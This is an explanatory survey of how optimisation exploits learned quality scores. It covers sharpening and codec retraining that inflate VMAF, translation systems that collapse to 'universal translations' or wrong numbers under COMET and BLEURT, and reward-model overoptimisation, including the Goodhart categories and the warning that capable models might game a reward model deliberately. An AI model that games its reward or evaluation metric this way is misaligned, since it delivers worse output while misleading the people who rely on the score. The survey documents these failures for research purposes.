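| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| AV1, normal mode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| AV1, VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

Sharpening lowered all four VIF numbers, so the 15-point rise in VMAF must have come from DLM, which rose to 1.07. Netflix had fitted the regression to clips damaged by compression and rescaling, which normally push these measures below 1, so it had no data for DLM values that high.

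The change barely reduced accuracy on ordinary compressed video. On two sets of rated clips, Li found that the correlation with viewers' ratings stayed the same, while typical scores fell by 1 to 3 points.

However, NEG did not stop every manipulation. When Siniukov and colleagues combined sharpening with brightness correction before compression, NEG scores rose by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022), a later paper, describes NEG as resistant to such preprocessing on its own but vulnerable when compression follows. The formula suggests that this is because sharpening can offset the effect of compression while $g$ stays below its limit of 1. For example, if compression alone would reduce $g$ to 0.7, sharpening the picture beforehand might bring it back to 0.9.

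A careful reader of the VIF and DLM formulas could have predicted in 2016 that higher contrast would raise the VMAF score, because their designers deliberately allowed for enhancement. The size of the increase was harder to predict because it depended on the regression.

### Is sharpening cheating?

Zvezdakova and colleagues argue that any change to the original should lower a metric that measures closeness to it. On this view, an encoder that sharpens the picture to raise its score is cheating in comparisons with other encoders. Siniukov and colleagues cite a test in which AV1's VMAF mode, which alters the picture before encoding it, reduced the amount of data by 37.91% at the same VMAF score. Without that alteration, the saving was 4.69%.

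Li argues that sharpening can improve a video for viewers if engineers apply it well, and that VMAF can detect this improvement, while PSNR cannot. But Li also argues that VMAF scores oversharpened video too highly. Netflix therefore recommended NEG for comparing encoders and the standard version for judging compression and enhancement together.

Much of this dispute is about what the score should measure. A company choosing an encoder has good reason to ignore sharpening, because it could add the same filter to any encoder. But a company that wants to know whether customers will like the picture should count any sharpening they like. The viewer test suggests that neither version of VMAF does this well. Standard VMAF scores rose by similar amounts for popular and unpopular changes, and NEG can lower the score of an enhanced frame whether or not viewers prefer it.

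Li said on the podcast The VideoVerse that Netflix wants to preserve the creative intent of its films, including their grain. A viewer might prefer a brighter, crisper picture that the director would consider wrong. In June 2026 Netflix released a new version, VMAF v1, which turns on the limit on enhancement by default. *VMAF v1*, thenote.app's summary of the announcement, gives creative intent as the reason for this change.

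Developers have continued to add sharpening to their encoders. streamingmeme's *add and optimize tune vmaf mode* describes a new mode for SVT-AV1, another AV1 encoder, that sharpens each frame without calculating VMAF. The mode sharpens noisy frames less to limit side effects.

### Training on the score

Tuning a few filters can produce only a small range of pictures. Training a neural network on VMAF allows far more variation, but it requires gradients, which the standard software did not provide. One earlier method trained a second network to imitate VMAF, and had to keep updating that network while the video or image compressor trained. Aistov and Koroteev (2023), in *VMAF Re-implementation on PyTorch*, instead rewrote VMAF so that gradients can pass through it. They used this version as a loss to train a filter that outperformed unsharp masking.

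Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, applied this code to three neural-network image codecs, each made up of an encoder and a decoder. They chose NEG because it was supposed to resist manipulation and had matched viewers' ratings best in a test of JPEG AI, a new image standard. They took trained codecs and trained either the encoder or the decoder further, with NEG as the only measure of picture quality. Each cell shows PSNR in decibels, followed by the NEG score for brightness.

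| Codec | Before | Encoder trained on NEG | Decoder trained on NEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | 31.6 / 79.8 | 29.2 / 82.8 | 13.9 / 85.1 |
| Mbt2018 | 31.7 / 78.8 | 29.9 / 82.5 | 20.9 / 82.0 |
| TCM | 35.2 / 87.2 | 31.9 / 89.4 | 13.6 / 89.9 |

NEG rose in every case. For the Cheng2020 decoder, the fall in PSNR means the typical pixel error rose from about 7 levels to about 52. PSNR is a poor guide to small differences in quality, but here the damage was visible. Horizontal lines covered the Cheng2020 pictures, and the other two decoders added fine checkerboard patterns. The limits on $g$ and DLM did not prevent this overoptimisation.

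Retraining the encoders did less harm, probably because the unchanged decoder could still produce only certain kinds of picture. Within the decoders, the last few layers caused most of the damage. Retraining only the last block of Cheng2020, which has about 10,000 parameters, lowered PSNR by 8 dB after one pass through the data.

As a remedy, Fingscheidt and colleagues mix NEG with two older measures, mean squared error and a version of SSIM. For encoders, they recommend giving mean squared error 20% of the weight and the other two 40% each. On Cheng2020, this kept about 60% of the gain in NEG and lost only 0.5 dB of PSNR. For decoders, they recommend 80%, 10% and 10%.

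The evidence for these exact weights is weak. The researchers ranked the mixtures by the same three measures they had trained on, and they inspected the pictures on their own instead of testing them with viewers. The decoder result may also depend on a misprint. One NEG score, 82.22, doesn't fit the scores around it in the table, and if the true figure is 80.22, the recommended mixture ties with two others. The broader finding is better supported, because every mixture avoided the collapse seen with NEG alone.

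Other recent work relies less on a single metric. *JND-Guided Light-Weight Neural Pre-Filter for Perceptual Image Coding* (2025) trains a small network to alter pictures before compression. It reports a data saving of 4.84% at equal VMAF on one set of videos, but also gives results for NEG, PSNR and other metrics, with overall savings of 2.80% to 4.72% on four datasets. A filter that only exploited VMAF's tendency to reward added contrast would be unlikely to save data on all of these metrics.

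Learned scores that judge a picture without the original can also be manipulated. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2025) warn that developers could use this to inflate their results in public benchmarks. Their defence adds random noise to many copies of a picture, scores each copy and takes the median, which limits how far a small change to the picture can move the score. That limit is guaranteed only for small changes, so it would not rule out the large distortions that the retrained decoders produced.

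VMAF v1 also adds a measure of distracting patterns that are absent from the original video. The method from which Netflix took DLM included such a measure, but in 2016 Netflix adopted only the part for lost detail. In *VMAF v1*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the old score sometimes favoured higher resolution at low data rates even when the resulting blockiness annoyed viewers, partly because DLM was less sensitive to such patterns. The new version should respond to lines and checkerboards like those in the retrained decoders' pictures, but only another round of training against the score would show whether a network can learn a different way to raise it.

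## Learned translation metrics: better than word overlap, and open to exploitation

Translation metrics score a machine's translation, usually by comparing it with a human translation called the reference. BLEU, the most widely used, counts the word sequences that the two share, so anyone can check it by hand. COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks fitted to human judgements of translations. They have usually agreed with human raters better than BLEU does, though not in a large comparison in 2025. Some translations that researchers produced to score highly on these metrics contained wrong dates and invented facts. One system translated hundreds of unrelated sentences into the same praise for a hotel.

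### Counting words and predicting judgements

BLEU finds what share of a translation's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples also appear in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is too short. Suppose the reference is "Green left the band in 1970". The translation "Green left the band in 1980" matches 5 of 6 words, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 quadruples, so

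$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} = 0.76$$

"Green quit the band in 1970" has the right meaning but scores only 0.54, because changing the second word breaks more word sequences than changing the last.

A learned metric instead predicts the rating a person would give. COMET-22 starts from a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, which turns the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and further layers turn these into a score. Its developers trained it mainly on ratings from the 2017 to 2019 rounds of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. MetricX-25 starts from a larger model, Gemma 3, and uses WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. BLEURT starts from the language model BERT and compares the translation only with the reference. Some learned metrics, called quality estimation metrics, need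 no reference. In one common rating method, MQM, raters mark each error, with a penalty of 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

The reward models that developers use to train chat systems do a similar job to learned translation metrics. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that CometKiwi, a three-year-old quality estimation metric, matched or beat two leading language models at evaluating translations in a reward-model benchmark.

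### Agreement with human raters in 2025

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of metrics with human ratings. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The first two columns show roughly how often a metric ranked two translation systems in the same order as the raters did, so guessing would score about 0.5. The second column excludes systems that their developers might have tuned to a metric. The last column shows how often a metric correctly compared translations of the same passage. The comparison did not include BLEURT.

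| Metric | All systems | Without possibly tuned systems | Same passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, using the reference | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Sentinel-cand (reads only the translation) | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |

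Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' strong results surprising, because learned metrics had done better in recent years. They suggest the harder, longer passages and the wider range of languages may have contributed.

Tuning seems to be another part of the explanation. Without the possibly tuned systems, COMET-22 improved to match BLEU, whose result hardly changed. Sentinel-cand improved the most, although it uses neither the source nor the reference and so can't measure accuracy. This suggests that tuning had improved qualities visible in the translation alone, such as smooth style, more than it had improved accuracy. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, which may also differ in other ways.

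BLEU also depends on good references. Its agreement with raters was 0.15 lower on language pairs with poor ones. In a smaller test with Spanish and Esperanto, *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that MetricX and COMET matched human ratings much better than BLEU did, although neither had been fitted to ratings of Esperanto translations. For translations into Esperanto, BLEU was close to random.

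### Choosing a translation by its score

A translation system normally builds a sentence word by word. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word each time, and beam search keeps several promising versions until the end. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding works differently. The system generates many complete translations and returns the one that is most similar, on average, to the others. With candidates $C$ and a metric $u$ that measures similarity, it returns

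$$y^* = \arg\max_{h \in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} u(h, h')$$

Each candidate serves as the reference in turn. The idea is that a mistake in one candidate is unlikely to appear in most of the others, so a candidate with few mistakes should be the most similar to the rest.

This works only if the metric gives each mistake enough weight. Suppose a metric starts at 100 and subtracts 10 for each difference in wording, plus a penalty if the years differ. The table gives each candidate's average score against the other two, for year penalties of 30 and 2.

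| Candidate | Wrong year costs 30 | Wrong year costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Green left the band in 1970 | 70 | 84 |
| Green quit the group in 1970 | 70 | 84 |
| Green quit the band in 1980 | 60 | 88 |

With the larger penalty, the first candidate scores 80 against the second (two differences in wording) and 60 against the third (one difference in wording and a different year), for an average of 70. With the smaller penalty, the third candidate wins because it has the most typical wording, even though the other two have the right year.

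### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET can favor translations with wrong numbers. They trained translation models between German and English, generated 100 candidates for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction, and used different metrics to choose among them. One translation chosen with COMET changed the year Green left the band from 1970 in the German text to 1980.

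They then counted the numbers that were wrong, excluding harmless changes such as "3 pm" to "15:00". The share was 4.4% when they chose translations with BLEU, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version fitted to MQM ratings. The pattern was similar for names.

Amrhein and Sennrich measured COMET's sensitivity directly by making small changes to correct translations and recording how far the score fell. Changing a noun lowered it by 0.232 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing a number by only 0.037. For comparison, the scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111. Using machine translations as references was not the main cause of the gap, which remained when they compared altered machine translations with human ones. They suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers in almost the same way.

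### Universal translations

Training on a metric can change what a translation system produces, whereas MBR decoding can only choose from what the system has already generated. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training, which lowers the risk, meaning the average loss over a set of candidates weighted by their probabilities. If one candidate has a probability of 70% and a loss of 0.4, and another has a probability of 30% and a loss of 0.2, the risk is 0.34. Training lowers it by moving probability to the second candidate. They first trained models in the ordinary way on six translation directions, then continued training on each of several metrics in turn.

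Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to produce a clumsy German text about a hotel's excellent location and helpful staff. Two nearly identical versions accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because BLEURT scores them highly against almost any reference. One of them scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

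The translation model's training data contained many similar hotel reviews, which helps explain why the model produced these sentences easily. The paper suggests that BLEURT's own training data had a related bias, but it did not test this by retraining BLEURT on other data.

Whether a model collapsed depended on both the metric and the language. BLEURT caused no collapse for translation into English. BARTScore, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it, led a German-to-English model to repeat "Mallorca!" many times. Training the English-to-German model on COMET raised its COMET score by 13% and lowered its BLEU score by 15%, without a collapse.

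### Why agreement with raters had not revealed this

Researchers usually measure a metric's agreement with raters on translations from ordinary systems, where its worst mistakes may be rare. But optimisation favours translations that the metric overrates. Suppose a metric badly overrates one candidate in 200. This would hardly affect its average agreement with raters, but if a system generates 128 independent candidates, there is a 47% chance that at least one is badly overrated. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 99%. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) confirms that larger sets of candidates give more opportunities to exploit a metric, although they also generally improve the translations.

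Even a direct test in the 2021 WMT round had missed COMET's weakness with numbers. COMET usually scored a correct translation above a version with swapped numbers, but real candidate translations differ in many ways at once. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that a metric must therefore weigh a wrong number correctly against other errors, which a test with only one difference can't check.

They also tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 examples to its 640,000 training examples. The added examples contained deliberate mistakes in numbers and names, and their ratings were lowered. With the largest reduction in ratings, MBR decoding made fewer such mistakes than with the original COMET, but still more than with the better of the two word-overlap metrics they tested. The repaired versions' agreement with human raters stayed within 0.006 of the original's on average, so someone comparing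 the metrics on agreement alone would have had little reason to prefer a repaired one.

### Higher scores without better translations

A translation with wrong numbers could still be better overall, since MBR decoding might improve it in other ways. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) therefore asked people to judge the translations. They generated 128 candidates for each passage with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used 17 metrics to choose among them, though some metrics covered only certain languages. The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs. XCOMET is a larger version of COMET that also marks errors in the text.

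| Chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Every metric gave its best score to translations chosen with that metric. The learned metrics also gave translations chosen with other learned metrics higher scores than greedy decoding, which could be mistaken for independent confirmation. But when raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, choosing translations with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding. For Chinese to English, translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse.

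In one example, a customer asks whether an order has been shipped, and the Chinese answer means "not yet, it can ship in the afternoon". MetricX and XCOMET both favoured a translation that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. XCOMET gave this translation a perfect score of 1.000, although the rater gave it 10 penalty points for inaccuracy.

Kovacs and colleagues found that single-metric decoding often made translations more fluent but less accurate. Here MetricX compares candidates only with each other, not with the source, so the method can select a fluent translation with invented content if that content appears in many candidates. Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older systems in those studies had more room to improve in fluency than newer ones, which are already fluent. Their study used only one rater per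 translation and one translation model, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

### Combining several metrics

Combining learned and word-overlap metrics was the most effective remedy in their study. Each metric ranks all 128 candidates, and the program picks the one with the best average rank. A candidate ranked 1st by one metric and 61st by another has an average rank of 31, so the program prefers one ranked 10th by both. This helps when the metrics make different mistakes. For instance, CometKiwi and COMET-22 both scored the out-of-stock translation lower than the greedy translation.

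The combination made significantly fewer errors than greedy decoding overall and had the best result in five of the six language pairs. The next table shows average error points for Chinese user reviews translated into English, where the trade-off was especially clear.

| Chosen by | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
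| Combined metrics | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

On Chinese news, however, the same combination had slightly more errors than greedy decoding (3.90 against 3.56).

Combining metrics also prevented the collapse that Yan and colleagues had seen in training. They measured variety with entropy, which would be 11.55 bits if all 3,003 test translations were different. After training on BLEURT alone, it was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common translations. After training on BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares word meanings, it returned to 11.55. Mixing BLEURT with the ordinary word-by-word training loss also kept the other metrics stable. However, Yan and colleagues did not ask people to rate the translations, and they warn that metrics may share undiscovered flaws.

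### Judging with a metric that was not optimised

Researchers often optimise one metric and report another, but the human ratings collected by Kovacs and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the bias. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, examined why by comparing the scores of individual translations. They first compared a large translation model with a small one, without optimising for any metric. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of sentences.

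Compared with greedy decoding, MBR decoding with COMET gave many translations higher COMET scores but lower chrF scores. Translations whose chrF score didn't change gained almost 2 points on COMET on average. Normally, when two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. Learned metrics often have similar training data and designs, and Yan and colleagues had found that metrics built on the same language model gave especially similar results.

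Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations from systems that were not tuned to COMET. For a tuned system, it replaces the COMET score with the prediction. On the 2024 WMT data, MintAdjust ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. It relies on the other metrics being less distorted than COMET.

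Large language models were not fitted to the same ratings, but they are open to the same bias when used as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score translations, citing the 2025 WMT results to show that XCOMET and MetricX scores no longer match human judgments well. Those results support using such a judge to compare whole systems, but GPT-4.1 did worse than BLEU at comparing translations of the same passage. The bias appeared when Pombal and colleagues chose translations with a small judge called Prometheus 2. The judge's average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. They did not test larger judges.

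### Repairing a metric one failure at a time

Another approach is to add a check for each known failure. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train language models to translate into languages with few reference translations, so they used the version of MetricX that needs no reference. Its scores run from −25 to 0 (best). When an English sentence should have been translated into Chinese, a Korean output scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. Some models trained with quality estimation scores as the only reward learned to repeat the source text.

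Liu and colleagues added a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match. If a 10-word source has a 20-word translation and only 10 words match, the precision is 0.5 and the recall is 1, which gives a score of 0.67. They multiplied this score by 20 and added it to the MetricX score. A model could still score well by writing in the wrong language, so they used a program to identify the language and gave any output in the wrong language a score of −25. The word-matching score then encouraged models to copy individual words from the source. The language check often missed this, so they added a second program to detect mixed languages.

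The model trained with the final reward clearly outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open model, across 1,414 language directions. Because MetricX was part of the reward, Liu and colleagues also judged the results using word overlap, a Gemini model and human raters. The extra checks are much easier to understand than MetricX, but they cover only the failures the researchers had noticed.

### Metrics that mark errors

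When a metric marks specific words as wrong, people can check those words. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues show in *CompactQE* that language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can produce a score, a list of errors and suggested corrections in one step. They report that these scores match human rankings of translation systems better than traditional learned metrics do.

Automatic error marking is not yet reliable. In the 2025 WMT round, Lavie and colleagues found that automatic systems were still much worse than people at locating errors and judging their severity. Marking errors doesn't necessarily make the score resistant to optimisation either. XCOMET, which was designed to mark errors, gave the out-of-stock translation a perfect score and the Korean output 97.9 out of 100.

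### Human evaluation at WMT

In 2025, the WMT organisers used automatic metrics to help decide which systems' translations people would rate. Some of the selected systems had translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, but the automatic filter had not flagged any major problem. Lavie and colleagues later tested how well different judges could identify the worst translations, using an F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms. For translation into Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

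WMT (2026) went further for its latest round, planning to have people evaluate all the main submissions except obviously broken systems and possibly the weakest unrestricted entries if there were too many. The organisers also decided not to publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic scores. To keep human evaluation affordable, they planned to choose dynamically which translations people would rate.

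The rules don't prohibit teams from using automatic judges to improve their translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that generates several candidate translations, has language models compare them in pairs, and submits the one with the most wins. On the previous year's data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and choosing the one with the highest score.

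## Reward models: how far a learned score can be optimised

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers use its scores to train chat systems or to pick the best of several answers. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and optimised a language model to score well on smaller reward models. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The curves were regular enough to predict results at untested levels of optimisation. Some developers now replace the single score with a list of written criteria. The criteria are easy to read, but language models have still learned to meet them while giving worse answers.

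### From preferences to a score

Developers fit a reward model to the same kind of data that direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses, pairs of answers labelled with the one that a rater chose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which assumes that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO's loss. As in DPO, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if the rater did so and 1.31 if not. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

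Engineers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of answers users see without changing the language model. The KL divergence from the original distribution is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The other way is reinforcement learning, usually PPO, with the score as the reward.

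Both methods favour answers that the reward model scores too highly. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this often happens because the answers differ too much from the training data, or because the reward model has learned features that merely tend to accompany good answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists typical results, such as long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before.

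### The gold score rises and then falls

Collecting enough human ratings to measure this would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

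They found that two simple formulas fit the average gold score $R$, measured from a starting value of zero. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the formulas are

$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation lowers it.

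Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ this gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning it gives $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients but don't give the values, so the next table uses invented ones. In both columns $\alpha$ is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-$n$ and 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

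| $d$ | KL divergence | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |

With these numbers, the ideal number of answers to choose from is about 147. Choosing from more would raise the proxy's score and lower the gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the gold score for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies led to higher gold scores, but proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

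A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence in these experiments. It only made training converge earlier, with an effect similar to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The regularity appears only in averages. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with scores of 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes that let water in, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model, which is also a learned proxy, scored the potholes higher than the correct answer. Gao and colleagues point out that their method can't capture the gap between the labels and what people want.

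A developer who has only the proxy can't use the formulas to find the peak, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from gold scores.

### More data and fresh data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They conclude that the highest achievable gold score grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

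Their argument treats answers as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of $m$ draws is, on average, roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean. Comparing every pair once takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, so 600 comparisons can rank about 35 answers and 300,000 can rank about 775. The approximation gives 2.7 standard deviations for 35 answers and 3.6 for 775, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about a third.

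The experiments tested the rule using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores and plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is right. The square root fit the larger proxies better when the labels contained no noise. According to the theory, the KL divergence should grow in line with $\ln M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase of about 2.3. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on a policy during training.

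Developers can also collect new preferences during training, so that the reward model is trained on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ reward models are used in turn, each for an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold score should be $\beta d\ln k$ higher than with one. With the invented coefficients above and $d = 2.72$, going from one reward model to two adds 0.94, and going from three to four adds 0.39.

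Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and for most methods the gains became smaller after the third, which broadly fits the prediction. Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

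### Larger policies and more accurate judges

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites this result but cautions that it rests on two sizes.

Rafailov and colleagues found that, in DPO and similar methods, models with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost at once, while those with 6.9 billion held up better. But in these methods one network acts as both policy and implicit reward model, so the benefit of larger models could come from either role. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the formula's logarithm may not be essential.

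Accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher gold ratings.

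When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, which ranks players by their wins against each other. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

Raychev and colleagues note that the two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. Another possible cause is that the verdict-only judges shared quirks with the gold model, which also gave only verdicts and had the same type of training. A limited check with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, Rafailov and colleagues had also found that, among models of the same size, accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of the resulting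 policy. As with translation metrics, average agreement does not reveal the particular mistakes that optimisation exploits.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures of proxies into four kinds. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens because a high score usually owes something to luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Suppose that an item's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. An item scores 5. Nothing distinguishes the value from the error, so on average each must contribute half, and the expected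 true value is 2.5. If the variances differ, the general formula for bell curves is

$$\text{expected value} = \text{score}\times\frac{\text{variance of value}}{\text{variance of value} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the error has four times the variance of the value, the same item has an expected value of 1. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to correct, because anyone who knows the variances can discount the score. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected value, so regressional failure can't explain why the gold score eventually fell.

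Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation leaves the range where the proxy worked. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra words have stopped helping.

Length can also illustrate causal failure. Length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

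In adversarial failure, someone deliberately games the proxy, as when an encoder developer sharpens pictures only to raise their VMAF scores. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not apply to models that could.

### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and giving answers no better than the original's. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve.

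For example, if the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than $x$ points is $1/x^2$, one answer in $10^{12}$ is overrated by more than a million points. Suppose a new policy produces such an answer once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves like the original. Errors above a million average two million, so the new policy's average score is about 20 points higher, although 99.999% of its answers are unchanged. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.00015, so a penalty on it would be very small. If the error instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 20 points would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

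However, Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are independent and both have light tails, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This requires that the value itself has no upper limit.

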